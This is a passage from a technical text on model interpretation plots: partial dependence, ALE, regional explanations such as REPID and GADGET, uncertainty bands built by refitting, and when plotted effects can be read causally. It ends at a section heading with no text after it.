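At ρ = 0.9 and x₁ = 2, Hooker's method gives 1.49, compared with 1.35 for ALE, 2.7 for the centred M plot and zero for PD. Hooker's method and ALE, which both account for where the data lie, give similar values.

Apley objects that some versions of functional ANOVA force the separate effects to be uncorrelated. When x₁ and x₂ are correlated, these versions can't return them as the separate effects in f = x₁ + x₂. Hooker's version does, because it doesn't impose that condition. Apley's stronger objection is practical. Hooker's method needs an estimate of the joint density of all the inputs, which is hard to obtain when there are many inputs, and it must solve for all the parts of the decomposition at once. ALE needs no density estimate and can produce one plot at a time.

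*NObSP* (Caicedo, De La Hoz and Alférez, 2026) presents a recent alternative that works only for neural networks. The last layer of many networks is linear, so the prediction is a weighted sum of the values in the layer before it, and the method relies on this. For each input, it runs the data through the network twice, once with only that input active and once with all the others active. It then divides the predictions into a part that belongs to the input alone and a part that the others can explain, which prevents double counting when the network represents two inputs in overlapping ways. The interaction is whatever the separate parts can't account for.

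On a synthetic benchmark with known component functions, NObSP scored 0.989 for reproducing those functions. KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values, scored 0.966, and Integrated Gradients scored 0.922. The last two methods aren't designed to draw curves, so the scores don't show that NObSP improves on ALE.

Caicedo and colleagues also state that their method avoids PD's extrapolation into unlikely combinations of inputs. That is doubtful, because the method makes only one input active by setting all the others to zero or to a baseline. For the house-price regressor, a baseline of zero represents a house with no bedrooms and, if location is a set of indicator columns, no location.

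## Drawing separate plots for groups that respond differently

A single curve cannot represent rows that respond differently. Suppose a regressor predicts hourly bike rentals and the plotted input is the hour. On working days, predicted rentals peak in the morning and again in the evening, when people commute. On other days they peak once, around midday. A slice shows only one of these patterns, wherever the analyst puts the anchor, and PD averages them into a curve that fits neither kind of day. ALE gives the same mixture, because every hour occurs on both kinds of day.

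An ALE plot that also shows how much the local effects vary, as in *RHALE* (2023), reveals such a mixture of effects but doesn't show which rows have which effect. Britton calls the remedy a regional explanation. It consists of a group of rows that the model treats alike, a short rule that describes the group, and a plot of how the prediction changes within it. The methods differ mainly in how they find the groups.

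### Choosing the groups by hand

In a stratified PD plot, which Grömping introduced, the analyst divides the rows into groups, for example quarters, by the value of one background input. The software averages the ICE curves within each group and draws each average only over the values of the plotted input that occur in that group. This leaves out the parts of the curves that extrapolate most.

Grömping tried this on the worst forest from the simulation described earlier, where the inputs had a correlation of −0.9 and the PD curve for x₂ was almost flat. When the rows are divided into quarters by x₁, the curves rise in the top three quarters and fall slightly in the lowest. This is much closer to the truth, but the curve for the lowest quarter should also rise, with an average slope of about +0.25. It falls possibly because x₁ and x₂ remain dependent within the groups. For normal inputs with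 an overall correlation of −0.9, the correlation is still about −0.7 in the two outer quarters and −0.4 in the two inner ones.

In the fuel economy data, Grömping divided the cars into fifths by horsepower and plotted predicted miles per gallon against engine displacement for each group. The predictions fall most steeply with displacement among the least powerful cars and hardly change among the most powerful. Grömping prefers this plot to a two-variable PD plot for highly correlated inputs, because it shows more clearly where the data support each curve. Powerful cars also tend to be heavier and have more cylinders, so grouping by horsepower probably reduces unrealistic combinations of those inputs too.

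The analyst has to choose which input to group by and where to put the boundaries. In the example from Goldstein and colleagues, the slope for X₂ changes sign at X₃ = 0. Dividing the rows into halves or quarters by X₃ separates the two slopes, but dividing them into thirds leaves a middle group that contains both and has a flat curve.

### Clustering the curves

Britton's method, VINE, starts from the ICE curves instead of a chosen input. It has three steps.

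1. Cluster the ICE curves so that those with similar slopes are together.
2. For each cluster, find the single split on one input that best separates its rows from all the others. This split is the cluster's rule.
3. Merge clusters whose rules use the same input and a similar threshold.

Britton found that, on several data sets, new predictions made from VINE plots were closer to the model's than those made from PD plots. Some improvement is to be expected, since a VINE plot contains extra curves.

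Herbinger, Bischl and Casalicchio (2022), in *REPID*, object that VINE requires the analyst to choose the number of clusters, and that its rules for different clusters can overlap. They tested VINE on a random forest fitted to 500 rows, in which the true slope of x₂ was −8, 0, 8 or 16, depending on x₁ and x₃. With two clusters, VINE correctly divided the curves by x₃, the stronger of the two influences. When they started with five clusters, VINE merged them into three, two of which still mixed curves of clearly different shapes. The underlying problem is that VINE forms the clusters before it looks for rules, so there may be no simple rule that describes them.

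### Splitting the rows with a tree

Herbinger and colleagues instead propose REPID, which forms only groups that a simple rule can describe. It tests every threshold on every background input and chooses the split that makes the ICE curves within each group most alike. Then it repeats the search inside each group, as a regression tree does.

Four rows from an invented bike-rental model show how it compares splits. Each centred curve is the row's predictions minus their own mean.

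| Row | Working day | Weather | 8:00 | 13:00 | 18:00 | Centred curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Dry | 10 | 4 | 10 | 2, −4, 2 |
| B | Yes | Wet | 6 | 3 | 6 | 1, −2, 1 |
| C | No | Dry | 2 | 8 | 2 | −2, 4, −2 |
| D | No | Wet | 1 | 4 | 1 | −1, 2, −1 |
| PD | | | 4.75 | 4.75 | 4.75 | 0, 0, 0 |

The PD curve is flat although every row's prediction changes with the hour. The loss is the sum of squared distances between each centred curve and the average of its group. With all four rows in one group, the loss is 24 + 6 + 24 + 6 = 60.

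Splitting by working day gives the averages (1.5, −3, 1.5) and (−1.5, 3, −1.5). Each row differs from its group's average by 0.5, 1 and 0.5. Squared and summed, these differences add 1.5 to the loss for each row, so the total for the four rows is 6. Splitting by weather puts A with C and B with D. Both averages are flat, so the loss stays at 60. REPID therefore splits by working day, which removes 90% of the loss.

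Without centring, the software might split on an input that only raises or lowers whole curves, and produce two parallel curves.

The share of the original loss removed by splitting on an input also measures how strongly that input interacts with the plotted one. Unlike the H statistic, this share doesn't depend on the inputs' separate effects. On the 500 rows used to test VINE, REPID split first on x₃, removing 83.5% of the original loss, and then on x₁, removing another 14%. With the true formula the shares would be 80% and 20%, so either the forest or the sample made the weaker interaction look slightly weaker than it is.

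A split never increases the loss on the rows used to choose it, and a group of one row has zero loss. The analyst therefore has to limit the tree, for example by setting a maximum depth, a minimum number of rows per group, and a minimum improvement relative to the previous split.

### One set of groups for several inputs

REPID works on one plotted input at a time, so the plots for temperature and hour can use different groups. GADGET, the method in the later paper by Herbinger and colleagues, finds one set of groups for several plotted inputs. For a group A and a plotted input j, the loss is

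Rⱼ(A) = Σₖ Σᵢ [hⱼ(xₖ, row i) − average of hⱼ(xₖ) over A]²,

where k runs over the grid values of input j that fall inside the group, i runs over the rows in A, and hⱼ is the effect of input j on one row. GADGET chooses the input and threshold that minimize

Σⱼ [Rⱼ(A_left) + Rⱼ(A_right)],

where j runs over all the plotted inputs. The analyst also chooses which inputs it may split on.

The effect h can come from three kinds of plot. For PD, h is the centred ICE curve, and with a single plotted input GADGET is then the same as REPID. For ALE, h is the change in a row's prediction across the interval containing its value of the input. For a SHAP dependence plot, which shows each row's Shapley value against its value of the input, h is the Shapley value. Shapley values divide an interaction among the inputs involved, so in a simple example from the GADGET paper, the regional SHAP slopes are half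 as steep as the PD slopes for the same model.

Herbinger and colleagues tested how correlation affects the splits. The response was 3x₁ when x₃ was above zero and −3x₁ otherwise, with x₃ and noise added in both cases, so the correct first split is on x₃ near zero. For each of four correlations between x₁ and x₃, they generated 1,000 rows and fitted a neural network, and repeated this 30 times. At correlations up to 0.7, GADGET split on x₃ first in every run with all three kinds of plot. At 0.9, it did so in all 30 runs with ALE, 29 with SHAP and 21 with PD. In the other runs it split on x₁.

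The network's test error at that correlation was close to the minimum that the noise allowed, so it did not reveal the problem. When Herbinger and colleagues replaced the network with an additive model that included the correct interaction, PD led to the wrong split only once. The wrong splits therefore came mostly from the network's extrapolation. The REPID paper proves that, for a given f, correlation between the plotted input and the others has no influence on the splits. But correlation affects what a flexible regressor predicts outside the data, and ICE curves include those predictions.

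However, ALE can lead GADGET to find too many groups. In another simulation with five true groups and independent inputs, GADGET typically found five with PD, but seven with ALE for boosted trees and nine for a random forest. SHAP also typically led to five groups if the software recalculated the Shapley values after each split. Without that computationally intensive step, GADGET usually stopped at two.

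### Checking for interactions before splitting

A fitted regressor's ICE curves are rarely identical, even when the data contain no interaction. Herbinger and colleagues therefore add a permutation procedure, PINT, to select the inputs to include in GADGET.

1. Compute the loss Rⱼ for each input over the whole data set.
2. Shuffle the responses among the rows, leave the inputs as they are, and refit the regressor.
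3. Compute the losses again. Any disagreement between curves now comes from noise and from the way the inputs vary together.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, for example 100 times, and keep each input whose original loss is above the 95th percentile of its shuffled losses.

PINT guards against false interactions that the regressor has fitted to noise or assigned to the wrong input because two inputs are correlated. In a simulation, x₁ interacted with x₂, while x₃ was almost a copy of x₂ and x₄ had no effect. Without PINT, GADGET split on x₃ in every setting and sometimes on x₄. PINT excluded both and nearly always kept x₁ and x₂.

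Herbinger and colleagues call PINT a procedure, not a formal test, because shuffling the responses creates only one of many kinds of data without interactions. Shuffling removes every effect, including the separate effect of each input. The visual test by Goldstein and colleagues keeps those separate effects in its artificial data, so it comes closer to testing whether an interaction exists. PINT can produce too many false alarms when inputs are strongly dependent and a false interaction is easier to learn than the true effect. It also requires refitting the regressor 100 or 200 times, which may be impractical for a large model.

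### Bike rentals on working days and other days

Herbinger and colleagues fitted a random forest to hourly bike rentals in Washington in 2011 and 2012. PINT kept only two of the ten inputs, the hour and whether it was a working day. They used ALE because the season and the two temperature measures are correlated. GADGET split the data once, into working days and other days, which removed 88% of the loss for the two inputs. The curve for working days peaks at the rush hours and dips around noon. The curve for other days has roughly the opposite shape, and the overall ALE curve shows neither pattern.

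They then let GADGET use temperature as well, because it seemed likely to matter. GADGET split the working days further by temperature, which reduced the disagreement among the hour curves by another 15%. PINT had excluded temperature because the temperature curves hardly differ between rows, but an input can still be useful for grouping the curves of another input. The forest's inputs include the number of casual riders, who are part of the total it predicts. The hour curves hold that number fixed, so they probably understate how much leisure riding changes over the day.

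Gkolemis, Diou and colleagues (2024) analyse the same rentals with a neural network and PD in *Effector*, a paper on a Python package for such plots. Their software also splits the hour curves first by working day, then splits the non-working days by temperature and the working days by year. The typical distance of a curve from its group average falls from 96 to 55 rentals. Both analyses agree on the main split, but GADGET used temperature to divide the working days, while Effector used it to divide the non-working days. The analyses used different models and different kinds of plot, and either difference could explain this.

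Effector also measures how much of the variance in the model's predictions the sum of the plotted curves reproduces. One overall curve per input reproduces 70.3%, and the accepted splits raise this to 90.2%. The gain from each split depends on the splits already made. Splitting the working-day effect by hour and year would add 5.5 percentage points on its own but nothing once the hour curves have been split, because both splits describe the same interaction. Effector therefore rejects it.

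The search for groups takes little time once the software has the predictions. With 10,000 rows and five inputs, the PD calculation took 0.27 seconds and the search added about a millisecond. In the developers' comparison with nine other libraries, checked in July 2026, only PyFD also found groups automatically and drew their curves, and it didn't support ALE. REPID and GADGET were available only as research code in R.

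### Groups that reduce extrapolation

A different kind of grouping addresses dependence between inputs. In *Model-agnostic feature importance and effects with dependent features*, Molnar, König and colleagues (2023) fit a tree that predicts the plotted input from the background inputs, without using f. Each leaf is a conditional subgroup, in which the plotted input should depend less on the others. The software draws a PD curve for each subgroup over the plotted input's range in that subgroup.

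For the 100 houses in the earlier table, a tree that predicts floor area would split on the number of bedrooms. The curve for one-bedroom houses would run from 50 to 100 square metres and the curve for five-bedroom houses from 100 to 200, so neither would include a five-bedroom house of 50 square metres.

These plots also separate an input's effect from its associations. Molnar and colleagues simulated data in which x₁ and x₂ had a correlation of about 0.72 and the response depended on x₁ but not on x₂. The M plot for x₂ still rises. The subgroup curves are flat, which shows that x₂ has no effect, but they sit at different heights because rows with a high x₂ tend to have higher predictions.

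Reducing dependence between inputs does not necessarily make the curves within a subgroup alike. In the example from Goldstein and colleagues, X₂ and X₃ are independent, so a tree that predicts X₂ gains no accuracy by splitting on X₃. The rising and falling curves stay in the same group and still cancel when averaged. GADGET can also produce groups whose curves are very similar but all extrapolate. An analyst with both problems can use GADGET with ALE, or use it with PD and check the resulting groups for unsupported combinations of inputs.

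A few splits can't completely remove a smooth dependence, as the correlations left in Grömping's quarters show. The type of tree also matters, because an ordinary regression tree separates groups only by differences in the average of the plotted input. If large and small houses have the same average age but the ages of large houses vary more, it may not separate them. Transformation trees, which Molnar and colleagues also tested, can detect differences in the whole distribution.

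### What the extra plots cost

Each group has fewer rows to average, which can make its PD curve less precise. Molnar and colleagues show that, if the plotted input is independent of the others, a subgroup's PD curve has n/nₖ times the variance of the overall curve, where n is the total number of rows and nₖ is the number in the subgroup. A subgroup with a quarter of the rows has four times the variance, or twice the typical error. GADGET's groups can offset this because the curves within each group are more alike. In a large data set with the pattern of the four-row example, splitting by working day would leave half the rows in each group but cut the variance among centred curves by 90%, so each group's average would have a fifth of the original variance.

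The splits can be unstable. When two background inputs are correlated, a small change in the data can change which of them defines the groups, and therefore the rule printed above a plot. Herbinger and colleagues acknowledge that tree methods have this weakness, although REPID's interaction scores were stable across repeated simulations. GADGET's groups can also change if the analyst fits a different but equally accurate regressor. The analyst could refit the model on resampled rows and report how often the first split recurs, so that readers can judge how far to rely on the rule.

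The number of curves grows quickly because each input needs one curve per group. For a spam filter with 57 inputs, Herbinger and colleagues first discarded the inputs whose ICE curves were nearly alike, which left 30, and then used PINT to reduce these to 12. GADGET then found five groups and removed 67% of the loss. Plotting 12 inputs for five groups still takes 60 curves, but they can be drawn in 12 panels, one per input.

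Using more groups can be worthwhile if the overall plot would hide a serious problem. Herbinger and colleagues trained a model on 3,373 defendants to imitate COMPAS, a commercial score for the risk of reoffending. On average, the model predicted only a slightly higher risk for African-American defendants than for white ones. GADGET split the defendants by age, at about 32, and by number of earlier crimes. The gap was especially large among older defendants with many earlier crimes and younger ones with few. These results describe the imitation model rather than COMPAS itself.

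The software overstates the reduction in loss if it finds and evaluates the groups on the same rows. A search over many inputs and thresholds will also find differences that are due to chance. PINT screens the inputs but doesn't check the thresholds. Effector requires by default that a split add at least one percentage point of explained variance, but this doesn't replace testing on new data. Molnar and colleagues recommend finding subgroups on the training data and computing the results on separate test data. Analysts can take the same precaution with GADGET by fixing the rules on one part of the data, then drawing the curves and recomputing the loss on the rest.

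## Choosing the evaluation data and showing the uncertainty

Holding rows back clearly makes sense after a search for groups. An ordinary PD or ALE curve involves no such search, so it is less clear whether to compute it from the training rows or from held-out rows. According to Heiß and colleagues, some practitioners prefer training data because there are more rows, and others prefer held-out data because the model may have overfitted. The better choice depends on where the error in a curve comes from.

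### Four sources of error

Let f₀ be the true function, which gives the average response for every combination of inputs. T(x) is the curve for f₀, and P(x) is the curve on the plot, computed from a fitted regressor f and a limited number of rows. If someone repeated the whole study many times with new data, the mean squared error at a point x would be

E[(P(x) − T(x))²] = (E[P(x)] − T(x))² + Var(E[P(x) | f]) + E[Var(P(x) | f)],

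where "| f" means that the regressor stays the same and only the rows used to compute the curve change. The first term is the squared bias, which has two sources, so there are four sources of error in all.

- Model bias: regressors of this type are wrong in the same direction on average.
- Estimation bias: for a given f, curves computed from n rows differ systematically from the curve that unlimited rows would give.
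- Model variance: new training data give a different f, and so a different curve.
- Estimation variance: new rows to average over give a different curve for the same f.

Suppose the true PD at 100 square metres is 230, and the curves from repeated studies average 222 there. Differences between models add a standard deviation of 5, and the choice of rows adds one of 2. The mean squared error is then 8² + 5² + 2² = 93, and averaging over unlimited rows would only reduce it to 89.

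For PD, the estimation bias is zero if the rows are independent of the training data. The estimation variance is the variance of the ICE values divided by n, as in the earlier discussion of subsampling. ALE is more sensitive to the number of rows. Before centring, and for a given allocation of rows to intervals, its estimation variance is

Σₖ σₖ² ÷ nₖ,

where the sum runs over the intervals up to x, nₖ is the number of rows in interval k, and σₖ² is the variance of their changes in prediction. With 1,000 rows and 40 intervals, each local effect is an average over about 25 rows, while each point of a PD curve is an average over all 1,000. ALE can also have estimation bias, because intervals have a width and some may be empty. If the plotted input has no interactions in f, σₖ² is zero.

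### Training rows, holdout rows or cross-validation

Permutation importance compares predictions with actual responses, so an overfitted model can look better on its training rows than on new data. PD and ALE are calculated without the responses, so the most obvious reason for using held-out rows doesn't apply to them. Heiß and colleagues could not rule out theoretically that reusing training rows causes some bias, so they measured it in simulations.

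They used three functions: one with two inputs correlated at 0.9, a standard test function with independent inputs, and a physics formula for wave interference. For each they fitted XGBoost, a boosted-tree program, and an additive model with smooth curves for single inputs and smooth surfaces for pairs. They tuned one version of each model to predict well and deliberately made another overfit. With data sets of 1,250 and 10,000 rows, they compared three procedures:

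1. Train on all the rows and compute the curve from the same rows.
2. Train on 80% of the rows and compute the curve from the other 20%.
3. Use five-fold cross-validation: train five models, each on 80% of the rows, compute each model's curve from the fifth it did not see, and average the five curves.

They repeated each combination 30 times and compared the curves with the true ones at about 100 points. The table gives the mean squared errors for x₁ in the correlated setting, with tuned models and 1,250 rows.

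| Model and plot | Training rows | 20% holdout | Cross-validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost, PD | 0.281 | 0.301 | 0.295 |
| XGBoost, ALE | 0.016 | 0.047 | 0.032 |
| Additive with pairs, PD | 0.005 | 0.009 | 0.005 |
| Additive with pairs, ALE | 0.002 | 0.015 | 0.010 |

Reusing the training rows to compute partial dependence (PD) did not visibly increase its bias. For the tuned XGBoost with 10,000 rows, the PD bias for x₁ was 0.414 on the training rows and 0.420 on the holdout. Bias was similarly unaffected in the other settings, even for models that overfitted.

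Small holdout sets hurt ALE most. Holding out a fifth of 1,250 rows leaves 250 for evaluation, or about 2.5 for each of roughly 100 intervals, so about eight intervals would be empty on average. For the overfitted XGBoost, the variance of the ALE curve for x₁ rose from 0.10 on training rows to 0.53 on the holdout, while the variance of the PD curve rose only from 0.082 to 0.086. The holdout models were also trained on 20% fewer rows, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the choice of evaluation rows.

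Cross-validation helped the overfitted models because averaging five curves cancels some of the differences between fits. It reduced the variance of the same PD curve to 0.051. The benefit was less consistent for ALE. The variance for x₁ was 0.15, still higher than with training rows, but cross-validation cut it from 1.02 to 0.66 when the inputs were independent.

For a well-tuned regressor, using all the training rows is a sensible default, especially for ALE. Okoli (2024), in *Statistical inference using machine learning and classical techniques*, recommends something similar for a different reason, arguing that the plot should explain the model that goes into use, which developers normally retrain on all the data after testing. Cross-validation is safer if the model may be overfitting, but its curve averages five models, so an auditor examining one particular regressor still needs that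 regressor's own curve.

The simulations cover two types of model with few inputs, and only single-input curves. They also assume the evaluation rows come from the same population as the training rows. If an insurer uses a regressor in a new region, the PD curve should average over customers there, because their values for the other inputs differ.

### What the errors at a correlation of 0.9 show

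On training rows, XGBoost's error for x₁ is 17 times as large with PD as with ALE. But each figure measures the distance from a different true curve. The true function is

f₀ = x₁ + x₂²/2 + x₁x₂,

where both inputs are standard normal. The true PD curve for x₁ is the straight line x₁, and the true ALE curve is x₁ + 0.45(x₁² − 1), which bends upwards.

The comparison shows that an estimated PD curve can be far from the true one. A squared error of 0.281 means a typical distance of 0.53 from a line that rises by only 1 per standard deviation of x₁. Variance contributes about 0.011 of this error, and the rest is squared bias, which averaging over more rows cannot remove. Increasing the training data to 10,000 rows helped only partly, lowering the holdout error from 0.30 to 0.18 for PD and from 0.047 to 0.005 for ALE.

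The additive model's PD error was only 0.005 on the same kind of data. This model has the right form for the function, so it can extrapolate well. XGBoost's error therefore probably comes from its predictions in the empty corners. With the additive model, PD had a lower error than ALE on the holdout and under cross-validation.

The figures also do not show that ALE is the better choice for someone who wants the effect of x₁ with x₂ held fixed. Over the part of the axis the experiment covers, even a perfect ALE curve would have a mean squared distance of roughly 0.2 from the true PD line, which is not much better than XGBoost's PD curve.

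Better predictions don't guarantee a more accurate PD curve. With 10,000 rows, the overfitted XGBoost's PD curve for x₁ had a lower holdout error than the tuned model's (0.10 against 0.18), although the tuned model had the lower error for x₂.

### Drawing a band by refitting

In a real study nobody knows the true curve, so the analyst can't calculate the bias. But they can estimate how much the estimated curve would vary with new data by refitting the regressor several times.

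1. Fix the grid using the full data set, along with the interval boundaries for ALE. Otherwise each resample has its own quantiles, and Okoli points out that the ALE values can't be combined.
2. Draw a new sample from the rows. A bootstrap sample has as many rows as the original, drawn with replacement. A subsample has fewer rows, drawn without replacement.
3. Refit the regressor on this sample.
4. Compute the curve with the refitted regressor.
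5. Repeat, and plot all the curves or the range that contains most of them.

Cook, Modig and Palmer (2024), in *Explaining Machine Learning by Bootstrapping Partial Marginal Effects and Shapley Values*, compute each curve from the bootstrap sample itself. They checked the procedure on a linear regression, for which textbook formulas give the uncertainty directly, using 2,874 house sales in Ames, Iowa. The procedure's standard errors for the PD slopes were within about 12% of the textbook values for every input, which is reassuring, although linear regression is the easiest case.

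They also draw bands for the slope of the curve, which help show whether a rise is real. For a support vector machine fitted to the same sales, the predicted price rises with lot size, but beyond about 15,000 square feet the band for the slope includes zero. For the stepped curves of tree-based models, the analyst can instead compute the rise between two chosen values in every refit and report its spread.

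Reading the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles from the curves requires many refits, and Okoli uses 100. With a slow regressor, a formula from Molnar, Freiesleben and colleagues (2023), in *Relating the Partial Dependence Plot and Permutation Feature Importance*, needs only about 15. They compute each curve from the rows left out of training and draw the band

average curve ± t × √[(1/m + c) × s²(x)],

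where m is the number of refits, s²(x) is the variance of the m curves at x, and t comes from the t-distribution with m − 1 degrees of freedom. The correction c is the number of left-out rows divided by the number of training rows. Without it, the formula treats the refits as independent, although they share much of their data.

Suppose 15 refits each use 63.2% of the rows, and their PD values at 100 square metres have a standard deviation of 4. Then t is 2.14 and c is 0.58. The band is ±2.2 without the correction and ±6.9 with it.

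Molnar and colleagues tested the formula with linear models, single trees and random forests. Without the correction, bands intended to cover the learner's expected curve 95% of the time did so only 33% to 59% of the time. With the correction, coverage was 80% to 98%, and generally better for bootstrap samples than for subsamples. However, the bootstrap duplicates rows, so if the software tunes the model on each sample, copies of the same row can end up in both the tuning and validation data.

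Molnar and colleagues found that coverage got worse as they added refits, because the formula keeps narrowing the band even though the data contain no new information. They recommend 10 to 20 refits. *xplainfi* (2026), which describes an R package for feature importance, applies the same correction to importance scores and recommends about 15. In its example, the corrected intervals are wider than the range containing the middle 95% of the refits, and the uncorrected ones are much narrower.

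These bands are pointwise, so the 95% applies separately at each point on the axis. The chance that the whole curve lies inside the band is lower. If only the shape matters, the analyst should centre every curve before computing the band, so that differences in overall height don't widen it.

### Bands from a single fitted model

Some software keeps f fixed and resamples only the rows used to compute the curve. This takes much less computation, but the band leaves out model variance.

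A band for a fixed model can omit most of the variance. For the tuned XGBoost in the correlated setting, with 250 holdout rows, the PD curve for x₁ had a total variance of 0.0123, of which only 0.0004 came from the choice of rows. The fixed-model band would be less than a fifth as wide as one that included both sources of variance. For ALE, the choice of rows contributed 0.0140 of a total of 0.0263, so the fixed-model band would be about three-quarters of the full width.

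Okoli used an additive model to predict average mathematics scores with data from 160 schools. With the model fixed, most of the ALE bands were narrow. When Okoli refitted the model on each of 100 bootstrap samples, the bands were generally much wider, and those for public and Catholic schools overlapped.

Okoli considers refitting essential for data sets too small to split into training and test sets, but accepts a fixed model for large ones. That is reasonable for describing the fitted function, but harder to defend if the curve is meant to describe the world. A large data set reduces both the variance between refitted models and the variance shown by a fixed-model band, but the band still omits the variance between refitted models.

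Refitting can also change how an analyst reads a curve. Molnar and colleagues fitted a random forest to predict heart disease from data on 918 people and drew an M plot for age. The curve from one forest had a bump around age 50. The average over 15 refits was smoother there and had a wider band, so part of the bump probably came from that particular fit.

Some models, such as Gaussian processes, estimate their own uncertainty. Molnar and colleagues found that PD bands based only on those estimates covered the true curve 34% to 71% of the time, because the bands omit the error from averaging over a limited number of rows. The true function in that test was additive, so for a linear model this error only moves the whole PD curve up or down. The low coverage is therefore weak evidence about errors in the curve's shape.

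### Bands for slices and heat maps

A slice has no estimation variance because it doesn't average over rows. But it includes all the model error at its anchor, while errors at different background values can partly cancel in a PD curve. Heiß and colleagues prove that the model variance of PD is never larger than the average variance of the individual predictions it averages. A slice can therefore look smooth and still vary a great deal from one refit to the next.

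To draw an uncertainty band for a slice, the analyst refits the regressor on each sample and recomputes f(x_S, a) with the same anchor a. If the analyst recomputed the medians for each sample, the curves would describe different houses, and the band would also include variation from the changing anchor.

A heat map can't show an uncertainty band, but a second map can show the standard deviation of the refitted surfaces in each cell. For an interaction, the analyst should compute the interaction contrast in every refit and measure its spread. The separate uncertainties of the four corners aren't enough to determine the uncertainty of the contrast, because their errors may be correlated.

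### Uncertainty that refitting misses

Missing values add uncertainty that ordinary refitting leaves out. Many analysts fill each gap once and treat the filled-in values as real. Golchian and Wright (2025), in *Imputation Uncertainty in Interpretable Machine Learning Methods*, deleted 10% to 40% of the values in simulated data and found that filling them in once made the PD bands too narrow. Multiple imputation instead creates several plausible completed data sets. The analyst refits the regressor on resamples of each one and combines the results. In most cases this brought the bands' coverage close to 95%, but it takes a lot of computation. For a data set of 1,599 wines with 40% of the values deleted, Golchian and Wright fitted 600 models, 15 on each of 40 completed data sets.

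Refitting one type of model also doesn't show what another type would have predicted. *Beyond the Single-Best Model* (2025) averages the PD curves of many models whose accuracy is close to the best, and draws a band by resampling the models. The band shows how stable the average is, not how much the models disagree. If half of 1,000 models gave a rising curve and half a falling one, the average would be flat and its band narrow. Drawing the individual curves behind the average would show the split.

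Bias is the most serious omission. For the tuned XGBoost at a correlation of 0.9, the PD curves for x₁ had a standard deviation of about 0.11 across repetitions but a typical bias of 0.54. A 95% band of about ±0.22 would miss the true line along much of the axis. Repeating the study doesn't reveal this bias because, as with Hooker and Mentch's forests, the refitted models tend to be wrong in the same direction.

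A narrow band is not evidence that the curve is right where the model extrapolates. Where the unsupported share is high, the analyst can draw the band as a dashed outline so readers don't mistake agreement between refits for support from the data.

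## When a plotted effect can be read as cause and effect

A PD curve describes a model's predictions, so even without statistical error it may not show what happens when somebody changes an input. Padmanabhan and colleagues describe PD as the average prediction if everyone had the same value of one variable. That sounds like an experiment, but the calculation leaves the other inputs as they were, including any that would change in reality.

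Zhao and Hastie (2019), in *Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models*, describe a pneumonia model that predicted a lower risk of death for patients with asthma. Under an existing policy, these patients went straight to intensive care and got better treatment. The prediction may have been accurate under that policy, but a hospital that relied on it to send asthmatic patients home would remove the care that kept their risk low.

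### The same plots under different causes

Suppose a regressor has learned f = x₁ + 2x₂, which is also the true average outcome for every combination of inputs. Both inputs have a standard deviation of 1, and x₁ causes x₂. Each extra unit of x₁ raises x₂ by 0.8, so their correlation is 0.8. The slice, PD and ALE plots for x₁ all have a slope of 1, while the M plot has a slope of 1 + 2 × 0.8 = 2.6.

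Raising x₁ by one unit raises x₂ by 0.8 and the outcome by 2.6. The 2.6 is the total effect of x₁, and the slope of 1 is the direct effect, the part that doesn't pass through x₂. The M plot shows the total effect here, provided that nothing else influences both x₁ and the outcome.

Now suppose that x₂ causes x₁ instead. Raising x₁ by 1 leaves x₂ unchanged, so its whole effect is to raise the outcome by 1. The M plot still has a slope of 2.6, but 1.6 of that comes from x₂ already being high in rows where x₁ is high.

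We can't tell from the data which explanation is right. *Epidemiology of exposure to mixtures* (Webster and Weisskopf, 2020) shows that two different causal diagrams can produce the same data and regression results. Its formulas give the last row of this table, in which x₂ has no effect.

| Why the inputs are correlated | Effect of raising x₁ by 1 | Effect of raising x₂ by 1 |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ causes x₂ | 2.6 | 2 |
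| x₂ causes x₁ | 1 | 2.8 |
| An unmeasured variable causes both | 1 | 2 |
| An unmeasured variable causes both, and another one raises x₁ but lowers the outcome | 3.5 | 0 |

In every row, the PD slopes are 1 and 2 and the M plot slopes are 2.6 and 2.8.

In the last row, PD understates the effect of x₁ by 2.5, compared with 0.9 for the M plot. Holding x₂ fixed makes the error 2.8 times as large, which Webster and Weisskopf call co-exposure amplification bias. Adding background inputs to a regressor therefore doesn't always bring its PD curves closer to causal effects.

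PD curves from one regressor can also show different kinds of effect. If x₁ causes x₂, the curve for x₁ shows a direct effect and the curve for x₂ shows a total effect, but nothing in the plots distinguishes them. *Generalised linear models for prognosis and intervention* (2019) describes how people misread regression coefficients in the same way, by treating several coefficients from one model as total effects, which is known as the "Table 2 fallacy".

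### The back-door condition

Zhao and Hastie point out that the formula for PD is the same as one that Judea Pearl published in 1993 for estimating causal effects:

E[Y | do(x_S)] = ∫ E[Y | x_S, x_C] p(x_C) dx_C.

The left side is the average outcome if somebody sets the plotted input to x_S, where "do" means the input is set rather than observed. The right side is the partial dependence if f equals E[Y | x_S, x_C], the true average outcome for each combination of inputs.

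Pearl's formula is valid if the background inputs satisfy the back-door criterion, which has two parts. To check them, the analyst draws a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effects.

- The plotted input does not affect any background input, directly or indirectly.
- The background inputs block every back-door path, which is any route from the plotted input to the outcome that starts with an arrow pointing into the plotted input.

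A route can follow arrows in either direction. If it runs through a common cause, including that cause among the background inputs blocks it. A collider is a variable that two arrows on the route point into. It blocks the route when left out, but including it, or something it affects, can open the route.

When x₂ causes x₁ in the worked example, the only back-door path runs through x₂, which is a background input, so partial dependence shows the causal effect of x₁. When x₁ causes x₂, the first part of the back-door criterion fails because x₁ affects a background input.

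The regressor must also be close to the true function wherever PD evaluates it. High accuracy on held-out rows doesn't guarantee this when inputs are strongly dependent, and Apley's neural networks are an example. In *Causal Perspectives on “Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables”*, Zhao (2024) lists overlap among the assumptions, meaning that each value of the plotted input can occur with all the relevant background values, and relates it to extrapolation.

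Zhao and Hastie applied the criterion to air pollution and house prices in the Boston data. They assumed that pollution affects none of the other inputs and that those inputs block every back-door path. The PD curves from three tree-based models suggest that prices hardly change with the concentration of nitrogen oxides until it reaches about 0.67 parts per ten million, and then drop. Zhao and Hastie leave open whether the drop is causal. Their second assumption is harder to defend because traffic noise, for example, could accompany pollution and lower prices, and the data don't record it.

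The order of events can make the first part of the criterion easier to defend. Zhao and Hastie studied the emotional tone of titles in data on 39,797 online news articles. Editors usually settle the title near the end of the publication process, so it is unlikely to have affected the other inputs. The number of shares varies with tone by up to 30% in the raw data but by no more than 10% in the PD plot. The smaller figure could still include the effect of something unmeasured, such as how newsworthy the story was.

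### What breaks the condition

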